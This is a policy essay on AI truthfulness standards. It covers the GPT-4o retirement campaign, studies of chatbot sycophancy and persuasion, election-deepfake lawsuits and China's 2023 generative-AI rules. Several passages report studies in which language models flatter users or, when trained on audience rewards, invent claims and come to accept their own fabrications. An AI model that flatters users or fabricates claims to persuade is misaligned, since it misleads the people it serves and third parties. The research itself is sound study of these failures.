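Wu used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. Wu checked its sorting of reasons on a sample of 200 but did not check its sorting of demands, so the figures for demands are less certain. None of Wu's categories covers a wish to have false beliefs confirmed, but people are unlikely to express that wish in a public post.

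Two of the campaign's proposals would conflict with a truthfulness standard even if its members wanted no flattery. The Legacy Tier would keep the model frozen, with "No updates, no modifications", whereas Evans and colleagues wanted the required accuracy to rise as AI improved. A frozen model would eventually fail the standard unless it was exempted. If OpenAI released the weights, it could no longer correct or withdraw the copies that people were running. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already trying to build substitutes before the retirement.

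The campaigners could fairly reply to the charge of defending sycophancy that OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update more than three months before the first protest, and that the July coalition wanted a version older than the update. But GPT-4o's answers had favored the user's side well before April 2025, as had those of its competitors.

### How much people prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what their users had done. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models did so 47 per cent more often than people did, counting only replies that took a clear position. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had found the writer at fault in every case, but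 the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. Overall, the researchers put the models' rate of endorsement 50 per cent above the human rate. The human answers came mostly from Reddit and advice columnists, so the comparison probably reflects American norms.

They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The replies on their side came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had disagreed with Reddit's verdict in all four cases. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify their conduct or to condemn it. The figures show how much higher or lower the average ratings were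 with the agreeing model.

| | Imagined dispute | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The preference for the agreeing model is clear but modest, and the experimental design may exaggerate it. In the second experiment, the other model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment compared approval with condemnation, and a balanced model might have pleased people as much as the agreeing one did. Each participant also talked to only one of the two models, once. People might tire of constant approval, and some ChatGPT users complained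 about the April update within days. Still, a company that trains its models on millions of ratings can turn even a small preference into a large change in how the models behave.

Work from 2026 suggests that users may want more than agreement. The campaigners had called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint by comparing generations of GPT models on psychological safety, and concluded that something other than empathy had changed. If so, a developer may be able to make a model less agreeable without making it less kind, though it would still have to persuade users of this.

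### Comfort, fiction and false beliefs

People who want an agreeable chatbot may want comfort, a story to take part in, or confirmation of something false. A truthfulness standard would affect each of these very differently.

Comfort rarely requires a false statement. A chatbot can tell a grieving user that the loss sounds terrible, listen patiently and never judge, which is much of what the people in Lai's study said they valued. The standard would interfere only when the comfort depends on a factual claim, such as that a lump is certainly harmless or that a former partner is sure to come back. Even then, the chatbot could gently say that it doesn't know.

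Fiction mostly falls outside the standard as well. A character in a story who claims to be a ship's captain deceives nobody, as long as the user knows it is a story. The difficulty is to tell when the story has stopped. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may ask it in earnest whether it remembers the first conversation or whether it can feel pain, and the reply is then a statement like any other. (Some laws on companion chatbots deal with part of this by requiring reminders that the user is talking to a machine.)

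The standard is meant to stop chatbots from confirming false beliefs. A chatbot that tells a user he is divine and chosen has stated a negligent falsehood by almost any definition. But most of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured is harder to classify. "You did nothing wrong" is a moral verdict on a quarrel that only one side has described, and no judge can look up the answer. Under the rule that Evans and colleagues proposed, the system could probably give that verdict if it presented it as its own impression. Counting how often a model agrees with its user would not help either, because a model can flatter a user by contradicting her, as when she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies that she did not.

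The broader duty that Wachter and colleagues proposed would cover more of this behavior, because it also applies to answers that omit vital context or give only one point of view. In the second experiment, the agreeing model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. A regulator who wanted to reduce sycophancy would need something like this duty, but users would resist it more because it would govern how chatbots talk to them about their own lives.

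### The case for letting adults choose

One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, held that "the choice of which model to use should remain with the user". Adults may already read horoscopes, hire a life coach who praises everything they do and ignore their doctor's advice. It is not obvious why they should need permission to use an agreeable chatbot, especially if they pay for it and know what it is like. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised adults more choice on the principle of "treating adults like adults", and it already lets customers adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Trade groups have since used similar arguments to defend systems with aims other than accuracy.

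The campaign also says that taking the choice away is itself harmful. In its survey of 604 users, 75 per cent said GPT-4o had improved their relationships with other people, and only 1 per cent said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used the model to cope with a disability, 79 per cent said the automatic switching had made it harder or impossible to use. The people who answered the campaign's survey were probably those who had gained most from the model, so the percentages are a poor guide to users in general, though they do show that some people believe they lost something valuable.

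The main reply is that users can't easily see the harm. Participants in the experiments described the agreeing model as "objective", "fair" and "free from bias", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical one. A user can knowingly choose a friendly tone, but it is much harder to knowingly choose flattery while believing it is honest advice. Surveys that ask such users how they are doing will tend to miss the problem. The effects also held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so a rule that protected only children or people with a mental illness would leave many others exposed.

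The consumer-choice argument also leaves out people who are affected by a chatbot but didn't choose it. A user who decides not to apologise after a quarrel because a chatbot took her side harms a friend or husband who never chose the product. Users did not choose the April update either, since OpenAI did not announce it in advance.

Cheng and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that preferences might shift once people could see the flattery. If they are right, a standard could let adults choose an agreeable style and still require the system to answer truthfully when they ask whether it is just telling them what they want to hear. That would meet most of the petitioners' stated demands, but it would protect only users who think to ask, as would the follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues proposed.

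### Users and attorneys general

The campaign has turned to public officials. In a February press release, it urged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI for luring customers into subscriptions with false promises about how long GPT-4o would remain available. Its researchers prepared their survey for the justice departments of California and Delaware as well as for OpenAI. But the campaign's main demands concern one company's product, and neither political party has taken up its cause.

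State governments had already organised against agreeable chatbots. On 10 December 2025 a coalition of 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, published a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. As Inside Investigator quoted it, the letter expressed "serious concerns about the rise in sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) listed several deaths that the letter linked to chatbots, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. The coalition asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. According to APH Networks' *State attorneys general warn Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, and other AI giants*, it also wanted outside auditors to check models for sycophancy. Two Republicans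 and two Democrats led the effort, so opposition to flattering chatbots was not partisan either.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the attorneys general treated sycophantic outputs as "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and argued that existing state laws on consumer protection and defective products might already make companies liable. They did not ask for a new law or for a body to judge what is true. This approach avoids much of the worry about capture, since a court can decide whether a product manipulated its user without ruling on every statement the product made. But it leaves companies unsure how much warmth is too much. The attorneys general also rejected the idea that only fragile people are at risk, referring in their letter to harm to people "without prior vulnerabilities" (copy published by the Iowa Attorney General).

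Florida, which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general called the case the first against them led by a state (Fortune, 2026). According to Keller Postman (2026), the law firm representing Florida, the state alleges that ChatGPT imitates empathy to make people share more and stay longer, and that OpenAI misled them about the risks. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

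Florida and the campaigners both accuse OpenAI of deceiving its customers, but they want opposite remedies. Florida considers the chatbot's empathy part of the deception, while the campaigners say they paid for that empathy and OpenAI deceived them by taking it away. The state has stronger means of enforcement than the users, whose leverage comes from their subscriptions. That leverage was enough to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025 but not to prevent its removal six months later.

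These users had more success influencing the models that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI said that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". So far they have affected what OpenAI builds more than what governments require. That could change if a legislature proposed a standard broad enough to cover how a chatbot comforts people, because the campaign already has petitions, surveys and more than a thousand personal testimonies to send to lawmakers.

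## Sellers and political campaigns that gain from misleading AI

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o were defending a chatbot that worked for them. An AI system that sells headphones or canvasses for a candidate works instead for a company or campaign, its principal, which wants to win over the person the system is talking to. The principal may benefit from the system's false statements even if it never asked for any.

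### How training on results produces falsehoods

Evans and colleagues explained in 2021 how reinforcement learning could lead an AI system to mislead people. The developer trains the system to write more text like whatever has earned high rewards, as with the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The system sometimes tries text that isn't predicted to earn the highest reward. The reward may be a paid reviewer's rating, or it may depend on what people do afterwards, such as buying the product, clicking on the headline or donating to the candidate.

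This process doesn't take truth into account, so if false claims sell and buyers don't punish them, the system learns to make them. Evans and colleagues thought audiences would often fail to punish false claims, because checking a statement takes longer than judging whether it is witty or appealing. The principal may have wanted only clicks, and the system may have little concept of falsehood, so the false claims may not be deliberate. Evans and colleagues expected the principal to notice the problem eventually, but a principal whose sales were rising would have little reason to fix it.

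The same process would train a system to be truthful if its audience reliably punished falsehoods. Researchers have since begun to test how people respond to false claims.

### Competing for simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed them to stay truthful. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories who commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments.

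El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for false claims. The results with text feedback are below. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training made no difference to the audience.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
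| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27 to 30 per cent of messages for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama, but a truthfulness standard would not cover most of it.

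However, training added only about three false pitches per thousand to Llama's sales messages, far too few to explain a win rate six points above 50 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than lying. With the simpler training method, Qwen's false sales claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent while its win rate hardly moved. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. Only Qwen's social media posts showed both a large gain and a large loss of truthfulness, with false claims nearly tripling.

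The main weakness is the simulated audience, whose members had no product to inspect. El and Zou acknowledged that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. The results also changed when the researchers replaced the life stories with bare demographic profiles. False sales claims still rose by 18 per cent on average, but false election claims did not rise on average. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, very close to the simulated result. However, they only compared descriptions and never received the products, so they could not check, for example, whether a watch case was really silicone.

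When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable limit on training for sales or social media, so OpenAI restricted campaigns much more than sellers.

### Persuading real people

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some political campaigns reportedly use AI to text with voters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured what makes such conversations persuasive. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then used an AI fact-checker to judge 466,769 of the models'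 claims, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

Several methods changed both persuasion and accuracy. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Picking the reply that a second model expects to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
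| Training on successful past conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Model size mattered less to persuasion than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Among open models trained in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points, and picking the most promising reply added 0.6 points in tests on commercial models. Talking to a model persuaded people 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message from it.

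Picking replies is the method closest to the process that Evans and colleagues described. At each turn, the model wrote at least twelve replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose among them. Accuracy fell even though nobody rewarded falsehood, but only by about two points. Training on successful conversations, which resembles El and Zou's simpler method, made the models more accurate, so rewarding results does not always reduce accuracy.

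Accuracy fell most when models made more factual claims. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model pressed for dozens of facts probably runs out of ones it knows well and starts to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average condition. With that combination, models made 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with between five and six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. A campaign that chose the most effective chatbot would expose each voter to six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

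The false claims were probably not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If false claims do not add to persuasion, a campaign with enough true things to say would lose little under a truthfulness standard.

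### Whether a persuader needs falsehoods

Some later work suggests that falsehoods can help a model persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models could use only a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easy to spot, and the reward depended on how far they raised a simulated juror's belief in guilt. With a sceptical juror whose belief in guilt began at 10 per cent, training raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most closely linked to a change of belief, but so was plain logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between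 these tactics, so training could favour whichever one the model found most easily.

The models also became worse at recognising fabrications, with later versions accepting more of the same invented claims as true. This comes close to the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues had warned about, in which a system comes to believe the claims it is rewarded for making. Such a system could pass a test of honesty but would fail a rule against negligent falsehoods, because it had access to the evidence. When the models were trained to spot fabrications, they learned to do so almost perfectly, but their behaviour hardly changed.

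When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each forbidden tactic, the models used less than half as many, but they ended up only about 26 per cent more persuasive than when they started. Models that had first studied clean arguments written by a stronger model gained 31 and 49 per cent in persuasiveness while cutting forbidden tactics by 72 and 61 per cent. A seller or campaign that can afford good examples may therefore lose less persuasiveness by being honest.

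Bargaining experiments have had mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reported strategic deception among agents trained for financial gain, and warned that the risk could exist wherever companies train agents to maximise profit. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent received rewards for business results over 50 training steps, half as many as in the Old Bailey experiment, and its rate of deception changed by only two points.

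*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that AI agents competing for contracts deceived by default, but that allowing them to deceive did not help them win. One group of models won 80 per cent of its multi-round contests when the instructions did not mention deception and 66 per cent when they allowed it. The agents lied in both settings, so the result shows only that heavy lying did worse than moderate lying.

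Audiences seem to be poor at punishing falsehoods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and again found that the number of claims predicted success. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so, but the audience could not tell the difference.

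The same experiments suggest how much an organization could gain by using AI honestly. Claude Opus 4.6, told to explain what donations achieve, raised giving to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The political effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, so a campaign would gain most from conversations shortly before a vote.

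In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much persuasive power each side of an argument would lose under a truthfulness rule. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

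| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction, the model was about as effective at promoting the theories as at debunking them. With it, promotion became roughly two-thirds less effective, while debunking worked about as well as before. A truthfulness standard would therefore hurt most those who use AI to argue a false case. Companies could comply and still sell products that work, but they would lose their best pitch for products that don't.

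Political campaigns might see truthfulness standards as unfair even if they had no wish to lie. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries they studied. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), this happened even though the models were explicitly told to be truthful. A neutral judge would then correct right-wing campaigns' chatbots more often, and those campaigns could easily mistake the corrections for bias.

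A campaign could also comply with a truthfulness standard and still mislead voters. David Rand, a senior researcher on both of the 2025 voter studies, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that flattery and misleading statements each predicted a persuader's success after accounting for other tactics. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic, so a rule against misleading statements would be hard to enforce. Persuaders, human or AI, almost never used misleading statements without also using false ones, but a ban on falsehoods would give them a reason to do so.

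Another remedy, disclosing that a chatbot is trying to persuade, doesn't require anyone to judge what is true. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to. Disclosure would probably make honest persuaders less effective too, so they might prefer a rule about accuracy.

### The lawsuits over election deepfakes

Open resistance to limits on misleading political AI has come mainly through lawsuits against laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. These laws restrict the people who post deepfakes and the platforms that carry them. They do not require AI systems to be accurate, but the lawsuits show who is willing to fight a rule against deception.

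On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

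Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on 17 September. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election material within 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it. The bill required satire to carry a label. According to MediaPost's *California To Court*, AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive posts about candidates and to let users report them, with exceptions for satire and parody.

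Kohls sued the same day. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says the required label was too large to fit on his videos. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's X Corp. filed their own suits, and the court combined the cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supported the state, according to Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025).

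California lost in court on both laws. In October 2024 the order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) temporarily blocked AB 2839 because the state had not chosen the least restrictive way to pursue its aim. In August 2025 the same judge, John Mendez, struck down AB 2655. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explained that he did so because a federal law, Section 230, already protects platforms from liability for what their users post, a reason that had little to do with deception.

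Later that month, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) also ruled for the plaintiffs on AB 2839. By the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's account, he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and that the state had chosen censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and counter-speech. The compulsory label would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's video broke it and partly because the law gave no workable test of harm to an election. Evans and colleagues had avoided a harm test for a similar reason.

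California appealed in September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655. The plaintiffs answered in March 2026. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supported them. The institute's record of the case lists no ruling on the appeal.

Minnesota has done better so far. Its 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown. The sender must know, or have good reason to know, that it is a deepfake, and must intend to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces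 the main parts of the appeals court's decision of 9 February 2026.

The court refused to block the law for now. It held that Kohls could not sue on the evidence he had offered because the law did not cover his video. A reasonable person, it found, would not mistake a video labelled as parody for the real Harris. Kohls argued that others might be afraid to share his work, but people had reposted the video more than 240,000 times. Franson could sue because her repost carried no label, but she had waited sixteen months to do so and had voted for the law. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

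X Corp. filed a separate challenge in 2025. On 3 December, a federal judge refused to rule for the company early because it had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* says that the appeals court denied Kohls and Franson a rehearing and that their case is on hold for possible coordination with X's. The trial court threw out Minnesota's declaration supporting the law because it contained citations that an AI system had made up.

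### Who went to court and who stayed away

The satirists want to say things that nobody should take literally. A law limited to realistic, unlabelled fakes would meet much of their objection, and the court in the Minnesota case read that state's law roughly this way. California's label did not satisfy them because it would have spoiled the work. The platforms, by contrast, don't want to review huge numbers of posts or answer for what their users say, and they would object to such a duty even if deception were always judged fairly. Free-speech groups joined the case on principle, since American law protects much false political speech.

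None of the plaintiffs claimed a right to deceive voters. Franson's position is the least clear, because she shared a video without the label that made it an obvious joke, but she said she posts such material for comedy and satire. A video that is satire on Kohls's channel can deceive someone who sees an unlabelled copy, so it is hard to tell satirists from deceivers by looking only at the video.

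Evans and colleagues listed people who want to lie among the likely opponents, but none appeared openly in these cases. Their absence is little evidence either way about hidden opposition, because people with no wish to mislead would also have stayed out. Anyone who did want to mislead voters could benefit from a win by the satirists and platforms without taking part. Sellers have even less reason to speak up, since US consumer protection law already forbids deceptive sales practices and a company could hardly argue in public for an exception.

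Some campaigns may also have had no reason to oppose the laws passed so far. California's AB 2839 required knowledge and malice, and Minnesota's law requires intent to hurt a candidate or sway an election. Both target fake depictions of people. A campaign chatbot that learned in training to invent crime statistics would probably break neither law, although the experiments suggest that a stream of such claims can be highly persuasive. A rule against negligent falsehoods would cover the chatbot whatever the campaign intended, and would give the campaign its first real reason to object.

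## China's 2023 draft rule that AI output be true and accurate

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft rule requiring AI output to be true and accurate, regardless of anyone's intent. The draft also made companies responsible for the truth of their training data. The CAC took comments until 10 May. In July it and six other government bodies issued a final version under which companies need only take effective measures to improve accuracy.

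### What the draft demanded

The draft's main clause, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*, stated that generated content "shall be true and accurate" and required measures to prevent false information. Companies training a model also had to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". A separate list of banned content included false information along with subversion, separatism and obscenity. The draft called both developers and deployers "providers" and made them responsible for whatever their systems produced.

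Read literally, the draft rule went far beyond the rule against negligent falsehoods that Evans and colleagues had proposed. It did not define truth and made no allowance for errors that a system could not have recognised. If every available source gave the wrong birthday for a minor poet, a chatbot that repeated it would still have broken the rule. DigiChina published specialists' responses to the draft in an April 2023 forum, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* Kimball Chen pointed out there that the draft left unclear whether an incomplete answer could count as true. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thought the requirement made sense for text but not for pictures, which the draft also covered.

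A company could have obeyed the output clause by having its chatbot decline nearly every question, but that would not have satisfied the data clause, which applied to the text a model learns from. Developers collect enormous amounts of that text from the open internet, including rumours, novels and outdated textbooks. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations* called fact-checking all of it a herculean task. Even that would not have guaranteed true output, since a model trained on error-free text still gets some facts wrong.

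The draft combined the two methods that Evans and colleagues had described. A provider had to submit a security assessment to the CAC before launch, which resembles certification. After launch, anyone could report bad output, and the provider then had to filter it out and, within three months, prevent it from recurring by retraining or similar means. ChinaTalk read the three months as a grace period and expected competitors to be among those reporting violations. Where no other law set a penalty, a provider that refused to make corrections faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500 to $15,000. The fine would have been negligible for a company the size of Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, but the authorities could also shut the service down.

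### What the final text requires

The final text took effect on 15 August 2023. The table compares it with the draft, using the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures", suited to the type of service, to increase accuracy and reliability |
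| Training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to increase the same four qualities |
| Banned falsehoods | False information | False and harmful information |
| After a violation | Filter the output and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment before launch | Every service | Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
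| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or closure, and fines | Warnings and suspension |

Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the main change as a shift from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. Under the draft, a provider whose chatbot got a poet's birthday wrong would have broken the rule. Under the final text, the provider would have to show that it had taken effective measures against such errors, perhaps by adding web search or training the model not to answer when unsure. Because the measures must be effective, a regulator still has some power over a company that makes only token efforts. The measures also depend on the type of service, so the regulator can presumably expect more from a chatbot that gives legal information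 than from one that writes stories.

One word added to the list of banned content matters nearly as much. The draft banned 虚假信息, "false information", while *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), a copy of the final Chinese text, has 虚假有害信息, "false and harmful information", so a harmless mistake no longer falls under the ban. The duty to correct the model also shrank. The draft applied it to any output that failed to meet the rules, including output that was merely inaccurate, but the final text applies it to illegal content. Harm is hard to prove, which had put Evans and colleagues off a harm test, but that difficulty matters less to a regulator with as much discretion as the CAC.

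The exemption for systems closed to the public makes more sense if the CAC cared mainly about what large numbers of people read than if the purpose of the rule was accuracy. Zou and Zhang also identify the safety of information content as a particular concern of the measures. MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI* gives medical diagnosis as an example of a use that is now exempt, although a false statement there could do far more damage than one in a casual chat. Other laws may cover medical software.

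### Who objected

Chinese critics of the draft mostly argued that nobody could comply with it. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* names several of them and reports that groups of experts wanted the two truth clauses changed or removed. Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, said it was impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of training data. Wang Bin of Nankai University's law school argued that a young industry will inevitably have some bad side effects and that regulating it too early would keep it from maturing. Zan Lingxiao, who works for a district prosecutor's office, wanted to punish people who use AI to spread misinformation instead of requiring the data and the output to be true.

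Zan's proposal would have made the rule depend again on a human speaker's conduct and left honest users of an inaccurate chatbot unprotected. A voter given the wrong registration deadline, for instance, would have had no grounds for complaint against anyone.

Other critics wanted to keep the rule but interpret it less strictly. In S&T Daily's *Setting Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that the key part of the output clause was its second half, on taking measures against false information. On that reading, a provider that took proper measures could comply even if its chatbot sometimes made mistakes. The final text adopted this interpretation. Even the state-run China Daily (2023) published a comment during the consultation predicting that the industry would bear heavy transaction and social costs.

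Industry representatives and lawyers also questioned whether anyone could guarantee the truth of data from the open internet or other AI systems, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023). The burden would have been heavier for small firms that build products on someone else's open model. They often cannot find out what data the model was trained on, so they could neither vouch for that data nor disclose it. China Policy thought firms in Beijing could get a head start because the city planned to assemble compliant training data.

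Some of these companies could influence the rules by helping to draft industry standards, as well as by sending in comments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry, introduced the country's first industry standards for assessing generative AI. More than 40 organisations drafted them, including Baidu, Xiaomi, NetEase and SenseTime, an AI company known for facial recognition.

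Not everyone wanted a softer rule. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, warned that AI could manipulate its users and so threaten the state. Zeng Yi, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that the technology was already advancing faster than the state could manage. But none of the critics China Policy quotes defended free speech or a right to say false things. Their objections fit the prediction for people who think a truthfulness standard is unachievable, and someone who agreed with the goal could still raise them.

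### How much the objections achieved

The final text met many of these objections. *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), an article for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concluded that the text had widely absorbed public comments. For example, seven scholars had published a proposal asking the CAC to require a security assessment only from services that could really shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does so.

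It is harder to establish which objectors persuaded the government. In their second article, Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies, along with research institutes tied to ministries, but write only that changes "appear attributable" to such feedback. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* gives industry consultation as the likely reason for the lighter burden. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a paper from the US think tank, makes the stronger claim that Baidu and other large companies "quietly lobbied" for changes. But the newspaper story it cites dates from 16 March 2023, almost four weeks before the draft appeared, so it cannot document lobbying against the draft. Baidu may well have lobbied, since it had just released its chatbot Ernie to a limited group of users and had an interest in the outcome.

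The timing also leaves room for doubt, because the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed. Officials may have followed the debate closely as it happened, or they may already have wanted to soften the draft.

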